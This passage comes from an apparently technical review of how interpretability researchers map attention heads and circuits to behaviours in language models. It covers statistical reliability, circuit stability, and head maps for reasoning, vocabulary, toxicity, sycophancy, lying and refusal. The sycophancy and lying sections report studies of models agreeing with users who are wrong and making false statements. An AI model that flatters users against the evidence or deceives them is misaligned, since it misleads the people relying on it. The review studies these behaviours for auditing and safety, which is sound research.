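Even a battery that separates behaviour from topic is only one sample of the prompts a researcher could have written. Another sample might give different scores, and so might another way of processing the activations. Bouwens found that rescaling the activations changed the order of the task categories. Some of this variation is chance, and chance results are more likely in a census because it runs thousands of tests at once.

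### Sixteen thousand tests

A census of 1,024 heads and 16 behaviour categories has 16,384 cells. Suppose a researcher tests whether each head is selective for each behaviour and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the head has no preference.) Even if no head had any preference, about 819 cells would pass.

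The problem remains even when some cells are truly selective. If 200 cells are, and the test detects 80 percent of them, the researcher will accept 160 true cells and about 809 false ones, so more than four in five accepted cells will be false.

Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000003 here. It keeps the probability of even one false cell below 5 percent, but it misses many real ones. A census can usually tolerate a few mistakes, so it makes more sense to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false cells among those accepted. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

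$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ results, where $q$ is the share of false results the researcher will tolerate. The reasoning is short. With a cut-off at $t$, chance produces at most about $mt$ false results. If $k$ results pass, the false share is about $mt/k$, which stays within $q$ as long as $t$ is no larger than $kq/m$.

Here is an invented case with ten tests and $q = 0.05$:

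| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 |

Six results pass without correction. Only one passes with the Bonferroni correction, which sets a limit of 0.005 for every test. Five pass with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The third result is among them, even though it is over its own limit, because a result with a larger p-value is within its limit.

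The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. Heads share the same prompts and residual stream, so neither condition is certain to hold. A stricter version allows any kind of dependence, but for 16,384 tests it makes every limit about ten times smaller.

Many researchers get p-values by shuffling the labels, but a census needs a very large number of shuffles. With 200, the number Frank used, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so the procedure can only accept either no cells or at least 1,631. Detecting a single selective cell would take about 328,000 shuffles. Pooling the shuffled scores of all heads requires far fewer, but assumes that every head is equally noisy.

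### Fresh prompts and split halves

Even a head that passes a corrected test may have an inflated score, because the researcher picked it for scoring high. If 1,024 heads have no effect and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve centered on zero, the top score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero on average. On new prompts, the same head's expected score is zero.

The remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another. This also means fewer tests. A researcher who chooses 20 heads for one behaviour needs only 20 tests on the second set, which raises even the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025. The sets must be separate, so the second can't include light rewordings of questions from the first.

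A split-half check asks whether the whole map repeats. The researcher divides the battery at random, scores every head on each half, and compares the two results. These scores are invented:

| Head | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| B | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| C | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The scores from the two halves have a correlation of 0.99, but only head A keeps its rank. The top two heads are A and B in one half and A and C in the other, a Jaccard similarity of 1/3. In both halves, A is strong, B, C and D are moderate, and E and F hardly matter. A report needs both the correlation and the top two heads to show that these groups are stable but most ranks are not.

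Each half has only half the prompts, so agreement between halves understates the reliability of the full battery. The usual correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, turns a correlation $r$ between halves into $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.60 becomes 0.75. A single split can also give unusually high agreement by chance, so researchers should average over many splits. Like cross-validation, though, this check can't be used to predict what happens when the writer or the templates change.

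### How much one component's score varies

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which ICML accepted in 2026, treat a component's score as an estimate of an average over all the prompts that could test a behaviour. They studied circuits, sets of connected components that carry out a particular computation, and scored the edges, which are the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. The score of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ is

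$$S(e,x) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $M_e(x)$ is what the edge carries on that prompt, $M_e(x')$ is what it carries on an altered version of the prompt, and $Y$ measures the model's preference for the right answer.

In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean, even when every effect was calculated exactly. With a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

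A battery with fewer prompts is more likely to rank components in the wrong order. Suppose one component's true average is 10 percent higher than another's, and each has a standard deviation of half its mean. If the errors are independent, a battery with 100 prompts per category will rank the two in the wrong order about 9 percent of the time. With 13 prompts per category, as in Bouwens's battery, this rises to about 31 percent.

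Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search for circuits on 100 resampled sets of prompts, for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, but the averages don't cover the same tasks, because the team wrote no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples for calling a circuit stable, and all three averages are below that.

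Settings mattered as well. The team tried seven versions of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a task where the model completes a year so that it is later than a given one. They used the circuit from one version as the reference, and the other circuits' similarity to it ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. The circuits had only 10 to 33 edges, so changing a few edges can change the similarity a lot. Still, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts, so their performance gives little reason to prefer one of those six.

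### Better estimates help with new samples but not new templates

Better estimation can remove some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared two ways of estimating an edge's importance from gradients. Both move the input in $K$ small steps from an altered prompt to the original and record the gradient $g_k$ at each step, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the activation $a$. The older method weights all steps equally, while theirs weights each step by how far the activation actually moved:

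$$I_{\text{old}} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

If an activation moves by 0.1 while the gradient is 5, and then by 0.9 while the gradient is 1, the old score is 0.5 × (5 + 1) = 3.0. The new score is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, which is closer to the change the activation caused.

One study tested stability by drawing four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits, using four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is close to a split-half check. The new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the old method's, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

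The map can change when the prompt template changes. Wu and colleagues found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A map averaged over both groups would describe neither very well. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every template.

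### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Low overlap does not prove that the model works differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". The team varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They drew three fresh sets of words for each of these five conditions and searched for a circuit in every model with each set, which gave 75 circuits.

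The circuits looked different. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. Random circuits of that size would score about 0.014, so the circuits had much in common. Taken alone, though, the small gap between these two averages could suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

The accuracy results did not support that reading. The team started with the edges found in all five conditions, then added those found only in one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the added edges helped almost equally across bands. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of a full circuit's performance.

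The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The team argues that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The model has redundant routes, and small differences between samples determine which ones the search keeps.

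The tests might have been too weak to detect a second mechanism, so Makou and colleagues built models that had one. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue word and to recall a memorised answer after another. Ablation confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In those models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This supports their answer for the copying task, but the main experiment varied only word frequency. A partial repeat on subject-verb agreement also found that circuits transferred well between frequency bands, although in one of the five models circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on the band they came from. Changing the template, as Wu and colleagues did, may require a different computation. Checking this requires testing each template's circuit on the other template's prompts.

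Makou and colleagues also labelled every head by its attention pattern: attending to the previous token, attending to the first token, finding an earlier copy of the current token, or spreading attention widely. The labels agreed across draws for 77 to 87 percent of heads. Some of that agreement comes from the uneven sizes of the groups. In the largest model, 67 percent of heads attend mainly to the first token and 27 percent spread their attention widely, so two random labellings with those proportions would agree on about 52 percent of heads. Halving or doubling the cut-offs used to assign the labels changed 7 to 35 percent of them.

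### Reversing the order of the prompt

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map of layers only reflects the order of information in the prompt. Their prompts contain facts, a logical expression and a query, as in "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". In a second version, the expression comes before the facts. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs of prompts in each order, covering 11 rules of logic. At every layer, they applied mean ablation to one part of the prompt and measured the effect on the answer.

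When the prompt gave the facts first, ablation did the most damage in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the expression, and late layers for the query. Reversing the prompt order kept this sequence but fit it into fewer layers, because the facts mattered one or two layers later and the expression and query a few layers earlier. All four models showed the sequence, though Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B processed the facts and expressions in earlier layers than the Qwen models did.

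This is good evidence that the relative order of facts and expressions does not depend on the layout. It is weaker evidence about the query, because the model has to answer immediately after the query in both versions. The maps also use only prompts that the model answered correctly in both the original and an altered form. For Qwen3-8B, that was 75 percent of prompts with the facts first and 54 percent with the expression first, so the two maps are based on somewhat different sets of prompts.

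Chen and colleagues sort the important heads into three roles: marking where one part of the prompt ends, moving information within a part, and looking up the value of a fact. The roles recur across the four models, but this doesn't show that particular heads do.

### Instructions or examples

A user can ask for a capital city with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* compared the two styles on 17 tasks in 13 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 percent of the heads whose output describes the task were the same for both styles. A head counted as describing the task if one of its top ten words matched a list of task words on at least 10 percent of the prompts, which is a fairly loose criterion.

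Patching gives stronger evidence. The researchers took the heads' average activations from prompts in either style and copied them into a prompt that states no task, such as "Japan:". Activations from the two styles raised accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect.

Whether the same task heads handle instructions and examples depends on what counts as a task head, and two reasonable definitions lead to opposite conclusions. Earlier research looked at function vectors, a different kind of task representation that also makes a model perform a task when copied into another prompt. The heads that produce function vectors were mostly different for instructions and examples.

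Prompts that led to correct answers also activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. A battery with many failed prompts could therefore give a relevant head a low score.

### Reading the word another way

The choice of activation can change the map even when the prompts and model stay the same. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained probes on 58 properties of words, such as how common a word is, how pleasant it seems, and how early people learn it, in ten models of 304 million to 32 billion parameters. These properties are not behaviours, and the probes measure only whether they can be decoded from the activations.

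The researchers obtained each word's activation in three ways: from the word alone, from the word in a fixed question about its meaning, and from an average over 50 natural sentences. They subtracted each probe's score on shuffled labels, then summarised each property's location by its centre of mass:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_l (l/L)\, s_l}{\sum_l s_l}$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $s_l$ is the probe's score at that layer minus its score at the worst layer. This measure is more stable than the best layer, which can shift by many layers when many score almost the same.

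Words read alone gave lower scores and later peaks than words in context, whose profiles were flatter and stayed at 80 to 90 percent of the peak through much of the network. The choice of method changed the results about as much as the choice of model did.

The order of the properties was more consistent. When Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged over sentences, properties such as frequency came earlier, and emotional and sensory ones came later. The rank correlation between any two models was above 0.30, and it exceeded 0.70 for some pairs with the same type of architecture. Ten of the 58 properties measure word frequency, which could inflate the agreement, but the correlations persisted without them. The agreement was noisier when the models read each word on its own.

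### What to expect from a second map

Broad depth bands are the part of a map most likely to repeat. They appeared again with a reversed prompt and across several models, although their boundaries moved by a few layers. Exact rankings of layers or components are much less reliable, and few of these studies used enough prompts per category to establish them.

Types of head role also tend to recur within a model and often across related ones. However, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models of about 1 billion parameters differed on a sentence-completion task like the one with Mary and John, both in which heads mattered and in which type of attention pattern carried the causal signal. A role found in one model therefore still needs to be tested in another.

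Lists of individual heads or edges repeat least, though a core of them recurs. To find that core, Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times, or five for models of 1 billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that most runs select. In their copying task, combining runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from word tasks, copying and short logic problems, so it is still largely unknown how well maps of refusal or flattery repeat.

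## What do the maps of layers and attention heads show?

Researchers have mapped language, reasoning steps, word choice, sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence), lying and refusal, mostly in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. In most of these maps, a small group of components matters more for one behaviour than a random group of the same size. Far fewer studies show that removing the group leaves other behaviours intact. Without that test, a group that many behaviours depend on can easily be mistaken for one specialised in a single behaviour.

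### Language units, and weaker evidence for reasoning and social units

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran their language localiser on 18 models. The ten in which they removed the selected units range from GPT-2 Large to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The localiser ranks units by the statistic from Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of items.

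In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1 percent is about 1,311 units. Across the ten models, removing even the top 0.125 percent (about 164 units in Llama-3.1-8B) lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Removing the top 1 percent lowered scores on judging grammar and sentiment much more than scores on two tests of inference.

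The selected units also responded less to arithmetic, C++ code and random characters than to ordinary sentences, so they don't respond equally to any well-formed input. This doesn't answer the objection about outlier units, and the comparison with the brain fails in an important respect. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason, but a language model without its language units cannot process the question, so the experiment cannot show whether it can still reason.

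The team looked for reasoning units by comparing activations on hard and easy arithmetic problems. They looked for social inference units by comparing activations on stories about a person with a false belief and stories about an outdated photograph or map. They then removed the top 1 percent of units in ten instruction-tuned models. If the reasoning units are specialised, removing them should do more damage on harder questions. On a test of 4,914 mathematics questions, it did so in three models: Llama-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. The team found specialised social units in four models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct but not Phi-3.5-Mini.

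AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that these systems may be sparser or harder to identify than the language network. They also used only one benchmark for each system and a single cut-off of 1 percent, which may be too high or too low.

For social inference, another likely reason is the small battery, which had only ten stories of each kind. If a unit's activity differs between the two conditions by one standard deviation, its expected $t$ is about 11 with 240 items per condition, but only 2.2 with ten. Even if no unit had any preference, the top 1 percent would score above about 2.6 by chance. A localiser this small could therefore select units by chance and miss ones that matter, so the six models that appeared to have no social units may still have them.

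### Eight functions in a chain of reasoning

*Cognitive Mirrors* split 570 reasoning questions into 3,402 smaller ones, using GPT-4o for the first draft and human annotators to check it. Each small question has one of eight labels, such as retrieval (finding something in the text), knowledge recall or logical reasoning. The researchers recorded every head's output on the five most informative tokens of each answer. They then trained one classifier on all the heads together to predict the label, and scored head $h$ for function $c$ by

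$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_h} \cdot x_h\right]$$

where $x_h$ is the head's output and $\hat{y}_c$ is the classifier's score for that function. A high value means that the *classifier* relies on the head. To find out whether the language model does, the researchers shrank the outputs of the top heads almost to zero.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the retrieval heads left 8 percent of the answers to retrieval questions similar to the originals, compared with 85 percent after removing the same number of random heads. For logical reasoning, the figures were 5 and 55 percent. The effect was smaller for mathematics, at 66 and 83 percent. These percentages measure how often the answers stayed similar, not how often they were correct.

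The most informative test swapped the heads of two functions. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed close to the original.

| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

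In Qwen3-8B, each group of heads matters for its own function and hardly at all for the other, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation holds in only one direction. Removing the retrieval heads disrupted recall at least as much as removing the recall heads did, although by a second measure of similarity, removing the recall heads disrupted it more.

The wider results are mixed too. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the mathematics heads left more answers to mathematics questions unchanged (80 percent) than removing random heads did (70 percent). In Qwen3-8B, removing the logic heads did no more damage than removing random heads, which already changed about 80 percent of the answers.

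The paper describes the important heads as sparse, but their number depends on the cut-off. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 35 of 1,024 heads score above 0.01 for inference, the fewest of any category. When the researchers instead cut each category's list of heads at the bend in its score curve, inference had 139 heads, more than the 59 for mathematics. *Attention in Space* (2026) applied a similar method to models that also process images, and found that fewer than 9 percent of heads scored above 0.001.

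The functions also depend on one another. When the researchers removed the retrieval heads throughout a chain of small questions in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the later mathematics, inference, logic and decision-making steps fell to zero. Each step starts from the answers to earlier ones, so a wrong number retrieved at the start would spoil the calculation even if every mathematics head worked perfectly. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the later steps use the retrieval heads.

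### Heads that separate "wait" from the next step

*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* maps the more specific behaviour of breaking off a line of reasoning to check it or try another. The main experiment used 500 mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers split the model's written reasoning into steps at each blank line, recorded every attention head's activation at those points, and trained a separate linear probe on each head.

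Some heads distinguished the two kinds of step with over 85 percent accuracy. Most of these heads were in the deeper layers, and some were in the middle layers. Probes on randomly chosen tokens had near-chance accuracy.

The labels are the weak point, because a step counted as a change of course if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". A head that attends to earlier occurrences of "Wait" would therefore score well even if it didn't contribute to the decision to reconsider. The random-token control doesn't rule this out, because it changes where the probe reads while the labels still depend on the word list.

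The researchers got better evidence by intervening on the 7 percent of heads with the highest probe accuracy (about 24). They subtracted a multiple of each head's average activation on steps that changed course. In one example, this cut the solution from 17 steps to 12, while adding the same vectors lengthened it to 45. All three versions reached the right answer. Over 100 problems, the number of steps rose and fell with the strength of the intervention, but hardly changed when the intervention targeted the 7 percent of heads with the lowest probe accuracy. So the high-accuracy heads can influence how often the model reconsiders. The test doesn't show that the model needs them to reconsider, and making words like "Wait" more or less likely might have much the same effect.

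### Heads that write countries, months and insults

Instead of asking what a head responds to, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, ask which words it writes. The team tried to rebuild each head's outputs from a small number of the vectors that the model uses to score next tokens. At each step, their method adds the token $j$ whose vector $d_j$ best matches what is still unexplained across all the prompts:

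$$j^{*} = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert r_i \cdot d_j \rvert$$

Here $r_i$ is the unexplained part of the head's output on prompt $i$. The method then refits the weights of all the tokens chosen so far and repeats.

When Mistral-7B was run on trivia questions, the first five tokens for one head in layer 25 were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". For a head in layer 18, they were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". To find the heads for a chosen concept, the team allowed only words from a list, such as country names, and ranked heads by how much of their variation those words could explain.

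They tested the country heads on a separate set of trivia questions by reversing the sign of the heads' outputs. Reversing eight of the 1,024 heads clearly lowered scores on questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. A simpler method ranked heads by the average score their outputs give to country names. Reversing the heads it ranked highest lowered results equally on both kinds of question. Those heads mattered for answering trivia but were not specific to countries, so whether the map showed specialisation depended on how the heads were ranked.

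Reversing a head's output is also a harsher test than zero ablation, because it changes the output by twice as much and makes a word the head usually favours less likely. The result shows that these heads can control the choice of country, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model needs them.

Most of these maps are maps of vocabulary, because a word list, such as a list of countries, defines a topic rather than a behaviour. The experiment on toxic language comes closer to behaviour. Basile and colleagues used a list of offensive words to find heads, then reversed 32 of those heads. The number of toxic replies fell to 66 percent of the original on one set of prompts and 49 percent on another. When they reversed random heads instead, the figures were 113 and 95 percent. Offensive words that the team had held back from the list also became rarer, so the heads cover more than the listed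 words, though they may cover only a wider vocabulary of insults.

The same method found heads that several tasks share. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that handles images and text, the top heads for two sets of digit images overlapped considerably. Reversing the digit heads also made the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

### Letting the model's activity choose the groups

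All of these studies chose their categories in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the neurons and the texts of three Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) at the same time. They looked for $K$ modules, each a set of neurons $U_k$ paired with a set of texts $S_k$, that maximise

$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \times \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

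where $\xi$ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second factor falls sharply if any module becomes tiny. Starting from a rough grouping, the algorithm moves one neuron at a time to its best module, does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

With ten modules, Qwen2.5-3B had one for writing, but with 20 it had separate ones for creative, formal and professional writing. A module for information retrieval lay mostly in lower layers, while one for mathematics and code extended into higher layers.

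A heatmap in the paper shows each module, or set of neurons, responding strongly to its own texts and weakly to the rest, but this is the pattern the algorithm searched for. The algorithm also had to put every neuron in exactly one module, so no neuron could be shared between modules.

Comparing the modules with existing labels for the texts is a more independent check. A classifier given only the average activity of ten modules in Qwen2.5-7B identified the category of unseen texts with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for groups from k-means, a standard clustering method. So the modules carry information about the kind of text, but k-means finds most of it. Yu and colleagues removed no modules, so their result is weak evidence about which neurons any behaviour needs.

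### The same heads for sycophancy and lying

For behaviours that matter to safety, the largest study of heads is a single-author preprint. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared sycophancy and lying in twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five developers. The sycophancy prompts contain a user's answer to a trivia question, which is either wrong or right. The lying prompts are statements that are either false or true, on different subject matter. For each contrast, Pandey scored a head by the length of the difference between its average outputs:

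$$w_h = \lVert \bar{o}_h^{+} - \bar{o}_h^{-} \rVert$$

Pandey then took the top $K = \lceil\sqrt{N}\rceil$ of a model's $N$ heads for each contrast. Two random lists of that length would share about $K^2/N \approx 1$ head. The real lists shared between 40 and 87 percent of their heads, with a median of 67 percent. Seven models also had a third list, for prompts that instruct the model to lie. The table shows how many of the top $K$ heads for sycophancy were also on each of the other lists.

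| Model | $K$ | Shared with true or false statements | Shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

Some heads write large outputs on any prompt, so they could appear on the list for every behaviour. To check for this, Pandey compared the list for sycophancy with lists for unrelated contrasts in sentiment and topic. The overlaps were 4 to 7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for contrasts that involve correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, a contrast that didn't involve correctness still shared 5 of the 15 heads, so about a third of the list may reflect general activity.

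The column names overstate what the contrasts measure, though. Both main contrasts compare a false claim with a true one. The sycophancy prompts differ in whether the user is right, not in whether the model agreed with the user. The overlap is good evidence that the same heads respond to false claims in two settings, which is less surprising than a shared mechanism for sycophancy and deceit would be.

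Ablation tests more directly how the heads affect behaviour. With the shared heads set to zero, Gemma-2-2B agreed with wrong users 81 percent of the time instead of 28 percent, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69 to 70 percent. These heads therefore help the model resist sycophancy. The same comparison is uninformative for Qwen3-8B because its accuracy was 50 percent both before and after, which is no better than guessing on true-or-false questions. In models of 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages no longer showed that the heads were necessary, which Pandey attributes to redundancy.

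This kind of map can reveal little about how a model behaves, as a comparison of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters shows. Version 3.3 has the same base as version 3.1 but newer training on top. It agreed with users who were wrong 3.5 percent of the time, down from 39 percent. Yet the lists for sycophancy and lying shared 51 of 72 heads in the new version and 57 in the old one. An auditor could not infer the roughly tenfold difference in how often the models give in from these counts alone.

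Pandey also tested agreement on matters of opinion, where no answer is correct. In five models, many of the same heads were on the list again, but they wrote in a different direction. The cosine similarity between the opinion direction and the factual one stayed below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and lying. Removing the shared heads had small and inconsistent effects on this kind of agreement.

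*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a similar mismatch between heads and directions. It compared three modes of sycophancy in 96 heads from six layers. The modes mostly used the same heads. Removing 26 of the heads harmed one mode more than the other two, but no head was selective for either of those two. Yet one of them had the most compact representation in the residual stream, where a few directions could reproduce nearly all of the behaviour. A behaviour can therefore be easy to read or steer at one point in the stream even when the heads that produce it also produce other behaviours.

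Ranking attention heads by probe accuracy gives yet another list. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), the 32 heads of Gemma-3 with the highest accuracy attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, which includes the user's disagreement. The 32 with the lowest accuracy spread their attention more evenly. Some of the high-accuracy heads may score well because they pass along information from that later text, and the decision to give in may happen elsewhere in the model.

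### Sycophancy and refusal at different depths

A small experiment posted on a forum seems to suggest the opposite. It used sparse-autoencoder features to look for sycophancy and refusal in layers 7 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Refusal peaked at layer 11 and sycophancy at layer 18, and the two shared none of their ten strongest features in any layer.

| | Pandey | Forum experiment |
|---|---|---|
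| Behaviours | Sycophancy and lying | Sycophancy and refusal |
| Models | Twelve | One |
| Component | Attention heads | Sparse-autoencoder features |
| Score | Size of the difference in a head's output | Estimated effect of a feature on the model's answer |
| Sycophancy prompts | The user gives a wrong or a right answer | A question with or without a claim that three other AIs chose a wrong answer |
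| Overlap | 40 to 87 percent of top heads | None |

The two results are compatible, because sycophancy could share heads with lying and still have little to do with refusal. The methods also differ enough to explain much of the gap between the results.

The choice of component explains part of the difference. One head can write many features, so lists of features should overlap less than lists of heads. Pandey's data allow a rough comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and lying shared 21 of the top 32 heads, while in the instruction-tuned version they shared 41 of the top 100 features at layer 19. The overlap was about a third lower for features than for heads, but still far from zero.

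The scoring in the forum experiment made an overlap harder to find. Before measuring effects, the experimenter kept only features that pointed in roughly the same direction as the average difference for each behaviour. If those directions differ between behaviours, the lists of features will differ too. The search also compared features only within a layer, and each layer has its own dictionary, so a refusal feature at layer 11 could never match a sycophancy feature at layer 18.

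Few features passed the threshold. At layer 11, for instance, three passed for refusal and one for sycophancy. Across the layers in the published table, at most nine matches were possible. If sycophancy and refusal shared features as often as sycophancy and lying did in Pandey's data, about four of the nine would have matched. None did, which is some evidence of a real difference, although the two studies selected their features differently.

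The prompts may explain why refusal and sycophancy appeared at different depths. The refusal battery compared openly harmful requests with harmless instructions from another dataset, and a model can often recognise a harmful request from a few words. The sycophancy battery required the model to work out the answer to an academic question and combine it with a claim about what others chose, which probably takes more layers. The strongest refusal feature distinguished harmful requests (activations of about 22 to 24) from harmless ones with similar vocabulary (about 3 at most). It therefore responds to more than individual words, but it could be detecting harmfulness instead of refusal. The strongest sycophancy feature was harder to interpret because it also fired on mathematical notation.

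A fair comparison would score all three behaviours in the same heads and features of one model, and label each reply by whether the model refused, gave in or lied.

### A catalogue of 131 behaviours

The broadest census claimed so far covers 131 behavioural directions in 17 categories, including refusal, hedging, verbosity and deference to authority. It scores individual attention heads in three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-3B, Phi-3.5-Mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The census comes from a preprint on Zenodo, a public repository that does not review deposits. Version 6.7, dated April 2026, claims that behaviours are separable within the models and that all three are organised in broadly the same way.

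Phi-3.5-Mini has 1,024 heads, so a table of its heads against the 131 directions would have 134,144 cells. At a threshold of 0.05, about 6,700 of them would pass by chance. The directions are also unlikely to be independent, since hedging and deference, for example, may often occur in the same replies. The catalogue is a useful list of behaviours that a census could include, but its claim of separability needs independent replication before readers can put much confidence in it.

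### Specialised heads or shared ones?

These maps could mean that a model has specialised parts, in which case removing the attention heads for one behaviour should leave other behaviours mostly intact. They could also mean that behaviours draw on the same set of parts, so that a head that matters for one will usually matter for several.

The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from tests that disable the components for each of two tasks and measure the damage to both. Retrieval and recall in Qwen3-8B pass such a test. The country heads in Mistral-7B and the mathematics heads found by Bair and colleagues pass a weaker test, in which removing or reversing the heads harms the target task more than other tasks. These cases all concern knowledge, vocabulary or calculation. For sycophancy, the evidence is a group of 26 heads that favour one of the behaviour's three modes.

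The reuse of heads across behaviours has broader support, since the overlap between sycophancy and lying recurs in all twelve of Pandey's models. But counting shared heads overstates reuse, because some heads are active in nearly every contrast, and a shared head may write something different for each behaviour, as with facts and opinions. The count can also understate reuse, because different behaviours may use different heads that do the same job, such as a head and its backup.

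The evidence best fits a mixture of the two, in which heads specialise in operations that several behaviours need. The digit heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B contribute to reading both handwritten numbers and traffic signs. Similarly, heads that respond to false claims would matter whenever a model judges a statement or corrects a user. This would explain why Gemma-2-2B's overlap fell from 13 heads to 5 when the second task no longer involved correctness.

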